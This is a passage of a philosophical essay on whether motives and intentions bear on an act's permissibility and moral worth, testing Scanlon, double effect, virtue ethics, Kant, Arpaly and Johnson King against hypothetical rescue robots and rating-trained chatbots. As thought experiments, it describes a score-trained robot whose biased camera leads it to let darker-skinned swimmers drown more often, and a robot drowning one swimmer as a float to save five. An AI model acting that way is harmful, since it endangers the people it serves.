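Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon make a similar observation central to their account of permissibility. Scanlon retells one of Thomson's cases in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* (2000). A dying patient is in great pain and wants the only drug that will relieve it, which will also kill him. His doctor dislikes him and gives him the drug, relishing the thought that she will never see him again. Her attitude is a serious moral fault, but it would be absurd to conclude that she may not give him the drug and that he must stay in pain until a kinder doctor arrives. Thomson thinks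 people go wrong here because they confuse whether someone may do a thing with whether doing it shows her to be a bad person.

Scanlon explains the mistake by distinguishing two uses of a moral principle. Before acting, people use it to find out which considerations count for and against their options. Afterwards, they can use it to criticise how somebody decided. Suppose a man could easily save a rival from death but lets him die to have one fewer competitor. We can criticise the man for wrongly treating his own advantage as a good enough reason. But letting the rival die was wrong because there was a decisive reason to save him, and that reason would have been just as strong if the man had let him die out of laziness.

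Scanlon's view goes further than Mill's because it sets aside the intention as well as the motive. For Scanlon, Davies's tyrant may pull his enemy out of the sea but may not torture him. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts*, introduces Scanlon's view with a milder tyrant, who spares an innocent man from torture purely for the publicity. Morality requires him to spare the man, and he does, but he doesn't care about the moral reasons for doing so.

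On this view, a machine can easily act permissibly. The reasons for the rescue are facts about the swimmer, and they hold whether or not the rescuer notices them. The fixed-rule robot cannot consult a principle before it acts, but the town council that put it there can, and under that principle the council would find no reason against pulling the swimmer out.

Scanlon allows exceptions. If someone starts confiding her plans to run for office to a friend who secretly intends to run for the same post, the friend should stop her from saying more. The friend's aim matters because the conversation rests on a false assumption about it. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon adds that an agent's aims can help predict what the agent will do next. A rescue robot that speaks to the swimmer in a worried voice might raise a problem similar to the friend's if the swimmer lets it do something to him only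 because he believes the worry is real.

Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, thinks that Scanlon's approach does not work for some acts. For example, a man tells your friends, in front of you, that you went out in the first round of a talent contest. It is true, and your friends would have found out anyway, but he says it only to humiliate you. Scanlon can say that the remark shows that the man is a bully, or that it exploits your vulnerability. Lillehammer answers that humiliating you is the act itself, and that anyone who understands this needs no deeper explanation of why it is wrong.

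Lillehammer also thinks Scanlon's theory rests on Ross's first argument, or one very close to it. Scanlon holds that questions of permissibility apply only to alternatives an agent can choose between, and that nobody can choose what to see as an ultimate reason. Lillehammer makes the good objection that people also settle on the means to their ends by judging what they have reason to do, so if judgement rules out choice, they cannot choose their means either, and hardly any act could be impermissible. The objection also suggests that Scanlon's position, like Ross's, would need a different defence for an agent that could select its own reasons.

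### Double effect

Some philosophers think that the agent's aim does matter to permissibility, and that it matters most when an act does harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. In later versions, a person may do something that has both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

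- the act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral;
- the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
- the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
- the good is important enough to justify allowing the bad.

The usual illustration of the doctrine of double effect is a pair of bombers. One destroys a munitions factory, knowing that nearby civilians will die. The other kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. Under the doctrine, only the attack on the factory can be permissible.

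We can build a similar pair of cases at the lake. In the first, a robot speeds towards five people clinging to a capsized boat, and its wash drowns a sixth swimmer, as the robot predicted. In the second, it holds the sixth swimmer under the boat to keep the five afloat, and he drowns. Under the doctrine of double effect, the robot may cause the death with its wash if saving five people is a grave enough reason, but it may not use the man as a float. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defends the doctrine by arguing that using someone in this way carries an offensive presumption that the victim is available for one's purposes. A plan to use the swimmer as a float seems to carry that presumption even if the robot feels nothing about him.

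The doctrine gives the *motive* no role. Both bombers may have the same motive, to end the war. It also doesn't separate a human who rescues out of duty from one who does it for pay, since an ordinary rescue harms nobody. It does support Mill, who takes intention into account, against Scanlon, who wants to do without it.

Scanlon tests the doctrine on hospital cases. If there is only enough of a drug to cure either five patients or one who is sicker, the staff may give it to the five. But if the five need organs, the staff may not withhold the drug from the one so that he dies and they can use his. Scanlon says the cases differ in what justifies an exception to the duty to treat him. Other patients' need for the same drug can justify one, but the usefulness of his dead body cannot. So although the intention that he die seems to make the difference, the verdict can be explained without knowing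 anyone's intentions, which is a considerable advantage when the agent is a robot.

Some defenders of the doctrine make it depend less on what a particular agent intends. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, argues that critics have misunderstood the role of intention in the doctrine, and that its apparent absurdities disappear once we distinguish types of act from particular instances. Frugé (2019), in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, considers possible intentions instead of actual ones. That would help with the fixed-rule robot, which may have no intention at all, because we could still ask whether someone might have done the same thing while intending only good. In an ordinary rescue, someone plainly could have.

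### Discrimination as a test

In *Motive and Rightness* (2011), Steven Sverdlik argues against Mill and Ross's view that the motive doesn't affect whether an act is right. He claims that at least one act would belong to a different moral category if the agent did it from a different motive, and that it would do so because the motives differ. By "motive" he means the ultimate desire that explains the act.

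Sverdlik's best example is a refusal to shake hands. People are normally free to refuse, but refusing out of racism seems wrong. He explains this with a form of consequentialism in which motives matter only through their effects. A racist motive may change how a person refuses, and it changes how others take the refusal.

Pendergraft, in a review also titled *Motive and Rightness*, agrees that motives matter but points to an awkward result, which Sverdlik acknowledges. If the racist hides his motive perfectly, it changes nothing that anyone can perceive, so on this theory it no longer makes the refusal wrong. Pendergraft adds that the refusal would still seem wrong if the man were mistaken about the other person's race. In Sverdlik's example of a motive that creates an obligation, a woman ought to take a walk with someone because she would do it from friendliness and her companion would appreciate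 that. Here, by contrast, Pendergraft thinks the obligation would vanish if she were mistaken about their relationship, even though her motive and her companion's gratitude stayed the same. So perhaps motives can make acts wrong but cannot make them obligatory.

Sverdlik must answer Ross's claim that people cannot choose their motives. He argues that an agent may be aware of two desires and able to let either guide what she does. She can then act wrongly from one and permissibly from the other. Crisp found this same gap in Ross's first argument.

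Lillehammer reports that Scanlon thinks racial discrimination is wrong partly because it insults its victims and partly because so many people share the attitude behind it that the victims lose access to important goods. Lillehammer thinks this account leaves out isolated cases. An official who demands to see someone's papers only because he enjoys the power seems to do wrong, even if nobody else behaves like that.

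Suppose two swimmers are in trouble at equal distances, and a lifeguard can reach only one but is permitted to save either. He chooses one because he despises the other's race. Ross would call this a right act and a morally bad action. Sverdlik can call it wrong if the lifeguard's contempt shows or has bad effects later. Someone who agrees with Lillehammer about the official might call it wrong even if neither happens.

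Suppose the score-seeking robot takes the lifeguard's place, and the camera that awards its score recognises light-skinned swimmers more reliably, so training has taught the robot to go to them first. The robot despises nobody, but across many rescues darker-skinned swimmers drown more often, and they have every reason to resent it once they find out why. Sverdlik's explanation and the part of Scanlon's about lost goods apply almost unchanged, which suggests that much of what is wrong with discrimination doesn't depend on a racist feeling. Any wrong that consists in the contempt itself would be missing. Anyone who thinks the lifeguard's choice was wrong *only* because of his contempt must say that the robot did nothing wrong in any single rescue, and can condemn only the pattern or the people who set up the camera.

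### Two virtue theories

Theories of virtue start from what a good person is like, so they seem the most likely to let the motive decide whether an act is right. In *Accidental Rightness*, Van Zyl (2009) tests two of them on the case of a doctor called Joe. Joe is eating a steak in a restaurant when another diner begins to choke on a bone. He is only irritated until he realizes that a death would spoil his dinner and a rescue would impress the whole restaurant. He then announces that he is a doctor and dislodges the bone.

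Rosalind Hursthouse holds that an act is right if and only if a virtuous agent, acting in character, would do it in the circumstances. By this definition, whether Joe does right depends on how his act is described, because a virtuous doctor would certainly help a choking man but would not save a life to show off. Van Zyl finds no clear answer in Hursthouse's basic definition and thinks that her fuller account of acting virtuously, which requires acting for the right reason, counts against Joe. According to Pendergraft, Sverdlik takes Hursthouse's theory to imply that motives don't matter to rightness.

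The same uncertainty applies to the robots at the lake. If they only need to do what a virtuous person would outwardly do, all three act rightly. If they must also act for a virtuous person's reasons, the fixed-rule robot fails, since no virtuous person wades in merely because a shape resembles a human body. The first reading is more useful for judging acts and closer to Hursthouse's definition. Even on that reading, a robot might fall short, because a virtuous rescuer would presumably also speak to the man and stay with him, which a robot might not do.

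Michael Slote's view is less ambiguous. He holds that the moral standing of an act derives entirely from the agent's actual motives or character. On his view, a prosecutor who convicts a defendant he believes to be guilty acts wrongly if he does it out of malice, even though he does his duty. Slote worries that if we judge acts only by their effects, we cannot distinguish admirable conduct from slipping on a banana peel and happening to help somebody.

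Fink's *Acting with Good Intentions* collects cases that make it hard to accept Slote's theory, on which the motive decides whether an act is right. Ramon Das describes a man who dives into a pool and saves a child only because he hopes to sleep with its mother. On Slote's theory, he acts wrongly. If he ought to resist his bad motive and has no other motive for diving in, it seems he ought to let the child drown. Daniel Doviak imagines a wicked man who will either hurt an innocent person from malice or refrain from a cowardly fear of prison. On Slote's theory, he seems to act wrongly either way. Slote replies that even a malevolent person can refrain, and that refraining doesn't express his malevolence. Fink answers that it may still express another bad motive. He proposes judging acts by intentions instead, because people can choose their intentions. His test is stricter than Mill's, because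 the rescuer must aim at saving the child as an end.

Slote's theory has a different problem with machines that have no motives, because it would count anything they do as right, however terrible. Under his criterion, as given in *Rightness and Goodness in Agent-based Virtue Ethics* (2011), an act is right if it comes from a good motive, or at least not from a bad one, and wrong if it comes from a bad one. The fixed-rule robot's rescue comes from no motive, and therefore from no bad one, so it counts as right. But if a faulty rule made the same robot push people off a bridge, that would count as right for the same reason.

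Slote could avoid this by counting a lack of care as a bad motive. He lists indifference to humanity among the bad motives, and according to a passage Van Zyl quotes, "deficient" motivation makes an act wrong. But then everything the robot did would be wrong, including saving a life. Or he could limit the theory to agents that have motives, so that it doesn't apply to the robot. This is the most sensible of the three options, but it leaves us needing another theory to judge whether the robot should have gone in. Van Zyl (2005), in *In defence of agent-based virtue ethics*, proposes letting the motives of a hypothetical virtuous agent determine what people are obliged to do. A machine without motives can meet that standard, but this change brings the theory much closer to Hursthouse's.

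Ross suspected that he and the defenders of such theories often meant different things by "right", and Van Zyl largely agrees. Joe's act wasn't right if "right" means "admirable", but it was if "right" means "what he ought to have done". This distinction settles the dispute about Joe, but it doesn't justify Slote's claim that the prosecutor acted *wrongly* even though he did exactly what his job required.

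The verdicts below are for an ordinary rescue, in which the robot brings the swimmer ashore, harms nobody and plans nothing further.

| Theory | Fixed-rule robot | Score-seeking robot | Reason-guided robot | Premise behind the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross | Right | Right | Right | Rightness belongs to the thing done, and a robot can do things |
| Thomson and Scanlon | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | The reasons for a rescue are facts about the swimmer, whether or not the rescuer responds to them |
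| Double effect | Permissible if possible intentions count; otherwise no verdict | Permissible | Permissible | A stored plan counts as an intention |
| Sverdlik's consequentialism | Right | Right, unless pursuit of the score makes this rescue go worse | Right | Motives count only through their effects |
| Hursthouse, if matching conduct is enough | Right | Right | Right | The standard is what a virtuous agent would do |
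| Hursthouse, if the reason must match too | Not right | Not right | Right, if representing the danger and acting on it is acting for that reason | A right act needs the right reason |
| Slote | Right, wrong or outside the theory, depending on how it treats a missing motive | Right if pursuing a score is a neutral motive; wrong if it amounts to indifference | Right if its response to danger is a form of care, or at least not a bad motive | Rightness derives from the agent's actual motive |

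## What earns credit for a right act, and could a robot earn it?

Ross said that a debtor who pays only because he fears a lawsuit does a right act, but that his action has no moral worth. Philosophers who agree with Ross about rightness disagree about what gives an act moral worth, and utilitarians can take part in this debate too. Nomy Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, points out that someone can value charity only because it promotes happiness and still think that a donor who wants to promote happiness deserves more praise than one who wants a smaller tax bill. She also distinguishes deserving praise from being someone whom others ought to praise. So a utilitarian who sees no use in praising a robot hasn't yet shown that the robot deserves no credit.

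### Kant's shopkeeper and philanthropist

Immanuel Kant set the terms of the debate in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). One of his examples is a shopkeeper who charges everybody the same fair price because a reputation for honesty brings in more money. For Kant, the shopkeeper does the right thing and so acts *in accordance with duty*, but he does not act *from duty*, which would mean charging fairly because duty requires it.

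Kant's philanthropist is a harder case. At first he helps people because he sympathises with them and enjoys making them happy. Kant thought such help deserved praise and encouragement but had no true moral worth. Then grief deadens the man's sympathy. Other people's troubles no longer move him, but he still helps them because it is his duty, and Kant says his action now has moral worth for the first time.

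Many readers find this perverse, since most people in trouble would rather have the cheerful helper. Kant worried that feelings are poor guides. The same sympathy that leads a man to save a friend from drowning may also lead him to hide the friend's theft. In the preface to the *Groundwork*, Kant complains that motives of the wrong kind have only a "contingent and precarious" connection to what morality requires. Barbara Herman, a modern interpreter of Kant, says that someone who acts from duty has an interest in the act's being right, and that because of this interest, it is no accident that the act is right.

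Johnson King (2018), in *Trying to Act Rightly*, finds that writers on moral worth all agree on very little except that an act lacks moral worth if the agent did the right thing by accident. They disagree about what counts as an accident.

### A shopkeeper whom greed never leads astray

Arpaly thinks that the shopkeeper's fair pricing would be accidentally right even in a world where some invisible hand made the profit motive reliably produce right acts. So on her view, the accident isn't explained by the unreliability of his motive, which would lead him to cheat a customer if he were sure that nobody would find out. She compares him to someone who reads Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a superior novel. The scandal has nothing to do with what makes the book good. According to Johnson King, Julia Markovits agrees that a selfish motive earns no moral worth,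 however reliably it leads to right acts.

Fair prices in such a world are no accident, because the invisible hand guarantees them. But the guarantee comes from how the market works, and if a person had designed the market, we might well credit that person. The shopkeeper contributes only his greed, which would have led him to cheat in a market where cheating paid.

This last remark concerns what he would have done elsewhere, and Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, argues that such remarks raise a problem for everyone in the debate. It seems plausible that a praiseworthy act is never right by accident, and that the worth of what people did doesn't depend on how they might have acted in other circumstances. But calling an act no accident apparently means that it would still have happened if things had been somewhat different. Isserow concludes that neither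 Kantians nor their rivals can keep both ideas without rethinking which kind of accident matters.

The reliable shopkeeper's conduct is as robust as anyone could want, yet he still seems to earn no credit, so he must lack something other than robustness. His prices are right because they treat his customers fairly, but that fairness plays no part in why he charges those prices.

### Acting on what makes the act right

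Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, divide philosophers of moral worth into two camps. One camp holds that an act has moral worth if and only if the agent does it because it is right. The other holds that the agent must do it because of the features that make it right. At the lake, the first camp would credit a rescuer who goes in because saving the swimmer is right, while the second would credit one who goes in because the swimmer will otherwise drown.

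Arpaly belongs to the second camp. She holds that an agent deserves praise for doing the right thing if the agent did it for the reasons that make it right. She argues that believing an act is right is neither necessary nor sufficient for credit.

To show that doing the right thing out of a wish to do right isn't enough, Arpaly describes an extremist called Ron, who thinks there is generally nothing immoral about killing people but that a Jew must not kill another Jew. He would very much like to kill Tamara, a fellow Jew, but refrains because he wants to do the right thing. Ron is correct that he ought not to kill her, and he acts on that belief, but Arpaly gives him no credit because Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong.

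Her example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who earns credit for helping Jim escape from slavery without believing that it is right. Huck has grown up believing that it is stealing from Jim's owner. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none, and decides to turn him in because he thinks that is right. When the chance comes, he can't go through with it, and he concludes that he is a weak and bad boy.

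Whether Huck deserves credit depends on what stopped him from betraying Jim. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thinks Huck was merely soft-hearted, and Arpaly agrees that he earns no credit if so. On the reading she prefers, Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself after weeks of talking to him, without ever reflecting on it. He even finds himself apologising to Jim, which his society would have thought absurd. If Huck can't betray Jim because Jim is a person, he acts for the reason that makes the act right, even though he believes it is wrong.

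Arpaly adds that, other things being equal, an agent deserves more praise the stronger the moral concern that led to the act. She contrasts Huck with the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, whose diaries record moments of compassion that he regarded as weakness. If Goebbels, tired after a long day, let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany, he might be acting for the same reason as Huck, but his compassion would be so shallow that he would deserve almost no praise. She also uses this view to disagree with Kant about the grieving philanthropist. She thinks he deserves more credit than someone who helps only when it is easy, because he cares enough to help even in grief, and she sees no need to suppose that he now has a different kind of motive.

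Markovits gives a closely related account in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Markovits, 2010), which has the same title as the robot paper by Baum and colleagues. She argues that an act has moral worth if and only if the agent's reasons for doing it coincide with the reasons that morally justify it. Like Arpaly, she gives Huck credit. They disagree about whether an agent deserves less credit when the right reasons moved her only by luck. Arpaly thinks little of someone who gives to charity on a whim because the phone rang and her credit card was within reach of the bed.

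Critics have objected that the reasons that move an agent cannot match in strength the reasons that justify the act, because moral reasons have two kinds of strength. They can be strong enough to *require* an act or only strong enough to *justify* it. The risk of drowning in a storm can justify a bystander in staying ashore, but it doesn't require him to, since he is still permitted to attempt a heroic rescue. Whatever moves a person to act seems to have only one kind of strength, which is how strongly it motivates him. This objection counts against an exact match in strength, but it does less damage to the simpler idea that the agent should act on the same facts that justify the act.

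Markovits herself points out that her account has implausible results if utilitarianism is true. In the drowning case, a utilitarian would say the rescue is right because it produces more happiness than anything else the rescuer could do, and Mill insisted that hardly any rescuer is thinking of that. A woman who dives in simply because a man is about to die would then be acting for a reason other than the one that makes her act right. On Markovits's account she would earn no credit, which is hard to believe. Markovits takes this as an objection to utilitarianism, since she doubts that utilitarians can find an equally plausible account of credit. A utilitarian could answer that the man's life is a large part of the happiness at stake, so the two reasons at least overlap.

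Arpaly's account has a similar gap, as she acknowledges. Nobody can fully say which motives earn credit until they know what makes acts right.

### Doing the right thing because it is right

Johnson King defends a version of Kant's view against both of them, in an argument she later published as a 2020 article. Her example is Finn, the soldier in *Star Wars: The Force Awakens* who frees a captured pilot. Asked why he is helping, he answers, "Because it's the right thing to do." She thinks his act has moral worth and Huck's does not.

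Her best example is a dancer who improvises a piece on stage. An expert in the audience notices that the dancer's movements spell out Thomas Gray's *Elegy* in semaphore, a system of arm signals. The dancer knows neither semaphore nor the poem. She meant to make those exact movements, and they are a rendition of the *Elegy*, but she performed it by accident because she had no idea she was doing so. Johnson King concludes that people do a thing of some kind by accident if they have no idea that their act is of that kind. Huck has no idea that his act is right, so he does right by accident. He is even worse placed than the dancer, since he has considered whether the act is right and decided that it isn't.

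One might object that the dance matches the poem only because of outside conventions, whereas Jim's humanity is enough to make helping him right. Johnson King replies that the rightness of Huck's act also depends on background facts. If Jim had been a serial killer, his humanity would not have made it right to hide him from the authorities.

Coates (2021), in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, defends the second camp by appealing to conditional reasons. Jim's humanity, for example, could be a reason for Huck to help him *provided that* Jim isn't dangerous. If Huck's loyalty depends on that condition as well as on Jim's humanity, it is much less surprising that he does the right thing. Coates holds that acts done for the reasons that make them right no longer look accidental once we take conditional reasons into account.

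Johnson King thinks Huck is praiseworthy for caring about Jim and for protecting a person, but not for doing right. In her phrase, he is praiseworthy *while* acting rightly. Arpaly also thinks well of Huck, and both think his concern for Jim explains what he did. They disagree about whether credit for a right act requires the agent to have some idea that it is right. This seldom matters much for people, because those who respond to somebody's danger usually also think they ought to help. It matters more for a robot, which might be able to respond to danger without being able to think that it ought to help.

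Paulina Sliwa, who also belongs to Kant's camp, made a stricter proposal in 2016. As Johnson King reports it, an act has moral worth if and only if two things are true:

- the agent does the right thing because it is right;
- the agent knows what the right thing to do is.

The second condition excludes Ron, because his belief that he must not kill Tamara is true but held for such a bad reason that it is hardly knowledge. It also excludes someone who sincerely wants to do right, has no idea how, and guesses correctly.

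Johnson King drops the knowledge condition. On her account, an act has moral worth if and only if the agent deliberately does the right thing, which means trying to act rightly and succeeding. She argues that people can do something deliberately without knowing that they are doing it. For example, the soldier Finn deliberately saves the pilot, but he can't know as they take off that he is saving him, because their enemies' ship is so powerful.

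Sliwa has a good answer to this example, because Finn may know that attempting the escape is right even though he doesn't know whether it will succeed. A better test is a lifeguard who sees trouble on two beaches. She thinks it slightly more likely than not that she ought to leave her own post, goes for that reason, and turns out to be correct. Johnson King can give her credit, but Sliwa can't. Johnson King's more lenient verdict seems better here, since people in hard situations often have to act on a moral judgement they are unsure of.

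Ron's case is harder for the lenient account. Johnson King considers a version of Finn who frees the pilot only because somebody once told him that it is wrong to imprison a man in a leather jacket. She accepts that it is natural to say he did the right thing by accident, even though he was trying to do right. She replies that philosophers already face a general puzzle about how wrong people can be about what they are doing and still do it deliberately, and that she can use whatever solution they find. Until they find one, her account cannot firmly settle cases that Sliwa's settles easily.

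A more familiar complaint about Kant's camp is that acting because an act is right seems cold. Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save only one of two people and saves his wife. If he is moved by the thought that she is his wife *and* that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, Williams said, he has one thought too many. Arpaly adds the example of Flaubert's Madame Bovary, who seems to be in love with the romance of morality. She sews clothes for the poor because it is moral to do so, and loses interest when her next lover appears.

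Johnson King thinks that critics of the desire to do right often make unfair comparisons. They tend to compare a person who wants to do right but has false moral beliefs with a person who wants to be kind and has true ones. If both have true beliefs, wanting to do right no longer looks like a defect. She also points out that the features that make an act right have explanations of their own. Sharing something out may be right because it is fair, and fair because it gives most to those in greatest need. People can be as mistaken about fairness as about rightness, so she sees no reason to give special credit for being motivated by features like fairness rather than by rightness itself.

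In *Moral Worth and Knowing How to Respond to Reasons*, Cunningham objects that the first camp is too conservative and that the second gives credit to people who make very serious moral mistakes. One might repair the second view by requiring the agent to have a roughly correct grasp of what the reason counts in favour of. This asks a little more than Arpaly does and a little less than Johnson King does. Huck might meet this requirement, since he is at least clear that Jim's being a person holds him back from betraying Jim.

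### Four rescuers and five accounts

The table assumes that the fee is the paid human's only motive and that a machine can act for a reason at all, which many philosophers dispute.

| Account | What earns credit | Paid human | Fixed-rule robot | Score-seeking robot | Reason-guided robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | Acting from duty | No | No | No | No, unless it acts because rescuing is its duty |
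| Arpaly | Acting for the reasons that make the act right; deeper concern earns more | No | No | No | Yes, though perhaps not much |
| Markovits | Acting for reasons that coincide with those that justify the act | No | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Sliwa | Acting because the act is right, and knowing that it is | No | No | No | No, unless it knows that the act is right and acts because of that |
| Johnson King | Deliberately doing the right thing | No | No | No | No, unless it is trying to do right |

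The paid human probably knows that he is doing right, so in Johnson King's sense he doesn't do right by accident. But he doesn't do it deliberately either, because he foresees that the rescue is right but does it only for the money. She would treat him like a soldier who knew that freeing the pilot was right but did it only to be near somebody whose name began with P. She thinks that foresight is enough for blame but not for praise, and she cites experiments by Joshua Knobe. His subjects blamed agents a great deal for bad side effects that were foreseen but not intended, and gave them very little praise for good ones.

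Most people who want a fee want other things as well. Arpaly describes a student who has always wanted to take calculus but doubts her ability, and is glad when her college makes it one of a few courses that meet a requirement. She might not have enrolled without the requirement, but it would be unjust to treat her like a classmate who enrolled only because she had to. In the same way, a nervous swimmer who cares about the drowning man may need the promise of a reward to get him into the water. Arpaly can give him some credit, and so can Johnson King if part of what moves him is the thought that he ought to go in.

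The fixed-rule robot may be more reliable than any human, but reliability alone would not earn it credit. Suppose the council bans swimming, so that the only people ever in the lake are those who have fallen in and are drowning. The robot's rule about person-shaped objects now picks out exactly the people who need help. But the robot is in the same position as the shopkeeper in the well-ordered market, because the ban has made its rule coincide with what matters without changing how the robot works.

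Arpaly's example of a teacher called Steve leads to the same conclusion. We think well of Steve, who hasn't missed a class in twenty-six years, because his record suggests that he is devoted to his students. We would reconsider if we learned that he follows a work ethic so blindly that he would have been just as punctual managing child workers in an unsafe fireworks factory. For Arpaly, a long record of good conduct is only evidence of concern, and other evidence can outweigh it. Because nothing in the fixed-rule robot's program refers to danger, the program outweighs ten thousand successful rescues as evidence.

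Human lifeguards also go by appearances, but they treat them as signs of danger. A lifeguard who sees a head low in the water and arms pressing down goes in without waiting to find out more. If a colleague shouts that it is only a training dummy, she stops, because she now knows that nobody is in danger. The fixed-rule robot can't use this information. Isserow might object that this comparison again appeals to what the two would do in other circumstances, but it does so only to find out what each of them was acting on in this one.

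Markovits comes closest to giving the fixed-rule robot credit. Johnson King notes that Markovits counts facts as moral reasons if they are evidence of what it would be best to do. A human shape in a lake is such a fact, so the robot responds to something that helps justify the rescue. It still seems wrong to say that the reasons coincide. The shape is a reason for the lifeguard because of what it indicates, and it doesn't indicate anything to the robot.

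Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, makes a similar point about a robotic vacuum cleaner whose sensors keep it from bumping into things. It avoids hurting the people in the room, but it treats them exactly as it treats furniture, even though the presence of a person is morally important.

Semler mainly criticizes chatbots trained on human ratings. People rank a chatbot's possible answers, and further training makes it more likely to produce answers that people would rank highly. When such a chatbot declines to write something sexist, Semler argues, it acts at best in accordance with moral reasons and not for them. She compares it to a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him, which isn't a moral reason.

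The score-seeking robot is in the same position. It rescues people because rescues raise its score, much as Kant's shopkeeper charges fairly because fairness is profitable. A well-designed score works like the invisible hand in Arpaly's market. The better the engineers design it, the more dependably the robot saves lives, but the swimmer's danger still affects its choices only as an opportunity to raise its score.

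Semler also argues that the chatbot's good behaviour is contingent, since it would have produced sexist text if the raters had preferred it. This is less persuasive than the comparison with the man and his joke, which concerns what moves the agent now. A kind person might also have been cruel after a different upbringing, and whether it matters that someone else instilled a motive is a separate question. The comparison also allows that training could produce a different motive. If a robot trained on a score came to respond to the danger itself, and went in even when it could tell that no points were available, it would no longer be score-seeking in the relevant sense.

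The reason-guided robot does better on the second camp's accounts. It goes in because a person is drowning, and on almost any moral theory that fact is at least part of what makes the rescue right. Acting for this reason satisfies the first part of Arpaly's condition. It also satisfies Markovits's condition, except perhaps on the strength of reasons, because the robot's ranking of its rules gives each reason only one kind of weight.

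Whether the robot earns credit depends on what its moral judge has taught it. Suppose the judge always explains its criticism by saying that a *ticket-holder* was drowning. The robot learns to rescue people who have paid to use the lake, and in a season when everyone has a ticket, it saves every swimmer who gets into trouble. It is now in Ron's position, because it does the right thing for a reason that has nothing to do with why a person's life is worth saving. Arpaly would give this robot no credit, though it has the same design as the one she might praise.

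It is harder to say how much credit the properly taught robot would earn. Arpaly treats moral concern as a kind of desire and names three rough signs of its depth: a person's emotions, what the person notices, and how much it takes to stop the person from acting. The robot could score well on the last two if it spots trouble early and puts rescue above everything else. It may have no emotions, but Arpaly regards emotions as signs of concern, not the concern itself, so their absence wouldn't prove that the robot lacks concern.

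The robot's safety in the water may count against it more. Arpaly discusses Aristotle's view that a soldier who defends his city only because he is drunk or incapable of fear isn't fully praiseworthy. On this view, a brave man defends it because he cares more about doing right than about his life. A human who swims out in rough water shows how much the other person's life means to her. A robot that cannot drown and has nothing else to do has nothing to lose by going in, so it shows very little, even if it acts for the right reason.

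For those who side with Kant, the same robot is in Huck's position or a slightly worse one, because responding to danger doesn't involve any idea that the response is right. Johnson King offers a test for whether someone has such an idea without putting it in those words. An agent passes if a person who fully understood the word "right" could infer that the act is right using only that understanding and what the agent recognises about the act. A thief who admits to taking someone's bag without permission can't plead that she didn't know it was stealing, because that is what "stealing" means. But "a person is drowning and this will save him" doesn't mean "this is right". People who understand both can disagree about whether one makes the other true, as they do when saving one person would leave five others to die. The robot that represents only the danger therefore fails the test.

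The design by Baum and colleagues complicates this verdict because their robot, on detecting danger, derives an obligation and rules out every action that doesn't fit it before attempting a rescue. Such a robot could be said to act from duty in almost Kant's sense, depending on what the label "obligatory" means in its program. If it means whatever the moral judge won't criticise, the robot is closer to an obedient employee, who may do the right thing without ever trying to. But the robot has a fair claim to be trying to act rightly if the label means what is in fact morally required, so that it would treat a good argument that its judge was mistaken as a reason to change its rules. It might then even meet Sliwa's stricter condition, if a machine can come to know that an act is right by being told and corrected.

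Semler requires something like this of any agent that responds to moral reasons. The agent must recognise them *as* moral reasons, and optimising for human ratings can't teach it to do so. Semler cites Arpaly for the idea that moral agents track what makes acts right, but Arpaly doesn't require this recognition. Huck doesn't recognise Jim's humanity as a moral reason to help him, and even thinks helping him is wrong. So anyone who gives Huck credit for helping Jim can't refuse it to the reason-guided robot *merely* because the robot has no concept of morality.

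They could still refuse it on the ground that Huck cares about Jim and the robot cares about nobody. A similar doubt applies to the robot with the label. *From duty for the right reasons* suggests that the two camps' ideas would be easier to combine if philosophers stopped assuming that moral beliefs purport to represent moral reality. If believing an act to be right is closer to an attitude such as approval, a programmer couldn't give the robot that belief just by adding the word "right" to its memory, because the robot would also need the attitude.

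## Can a machine have a motive at all?

Arpaly could credit the reason-guided robot only if the swimmer's danger moves it to act, and Mill's description of a motive as a feeling makes that doubtful. If Mill meant "feeling" strictly, a machine can have a motive only if it has phenomenal consciousness, meaning there is something it is like to be that machine. Many philosophers now use "motive" more loosely for whatever state moves an agent to act, whether or not the agent feels it.

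Having a motive is also less demanding than being a moral agent. A dog that drags a child out of a pond presumably wants something, perhaps its trainer's approval, but nobody holds it to moral standards. The philosopher Himma draws a similar line in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*. Dogs are agents because they perform acts, while trees are not because they only grow leaves. A moral agent is one that is accountable for its behaviour. Most of the debate about machines concerns moral agency, so an argument that a machine isn't a moral agent may leave open whether it has motives.

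### Why sceptics tie reasons to feeling

Himma says that a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and to tell right from wrong. Telling right from wrong requires moral concepts, a grasp of basic principles such as the wrongness of harming people without good cause, and the ability to see when a principle applies. Himma thinks that all of these requirements presuppose consciousness, though none of them includes it explicitly. He also argues that praise and blame make sense only for beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame.

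This last argument is weaker than it looks. People honour a lifeguard who died during a rescue, although she will never feel proud of it. This suggests that praise depends on what someone did and why, not on how they will feel when they hear it. But the lifeguard was conscious when she went in, so the example doesn't show that a machine could deserve praise.

*Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) gives a fuller sceptical case. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary physical duplicate of a person that behaves exactly like the person but has no experiences. Véliz thinks algorithms are something like zombies because they do some of the things that moral agents do, such as choosing whom to hire, but lack sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Moor distinguishes machines that can work out ethical answers for themselves from "full" ethical agents, which are also conscious. Véliz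 rejects this distinction because she thinks nothing could work out ethical answers for itself without sentience.

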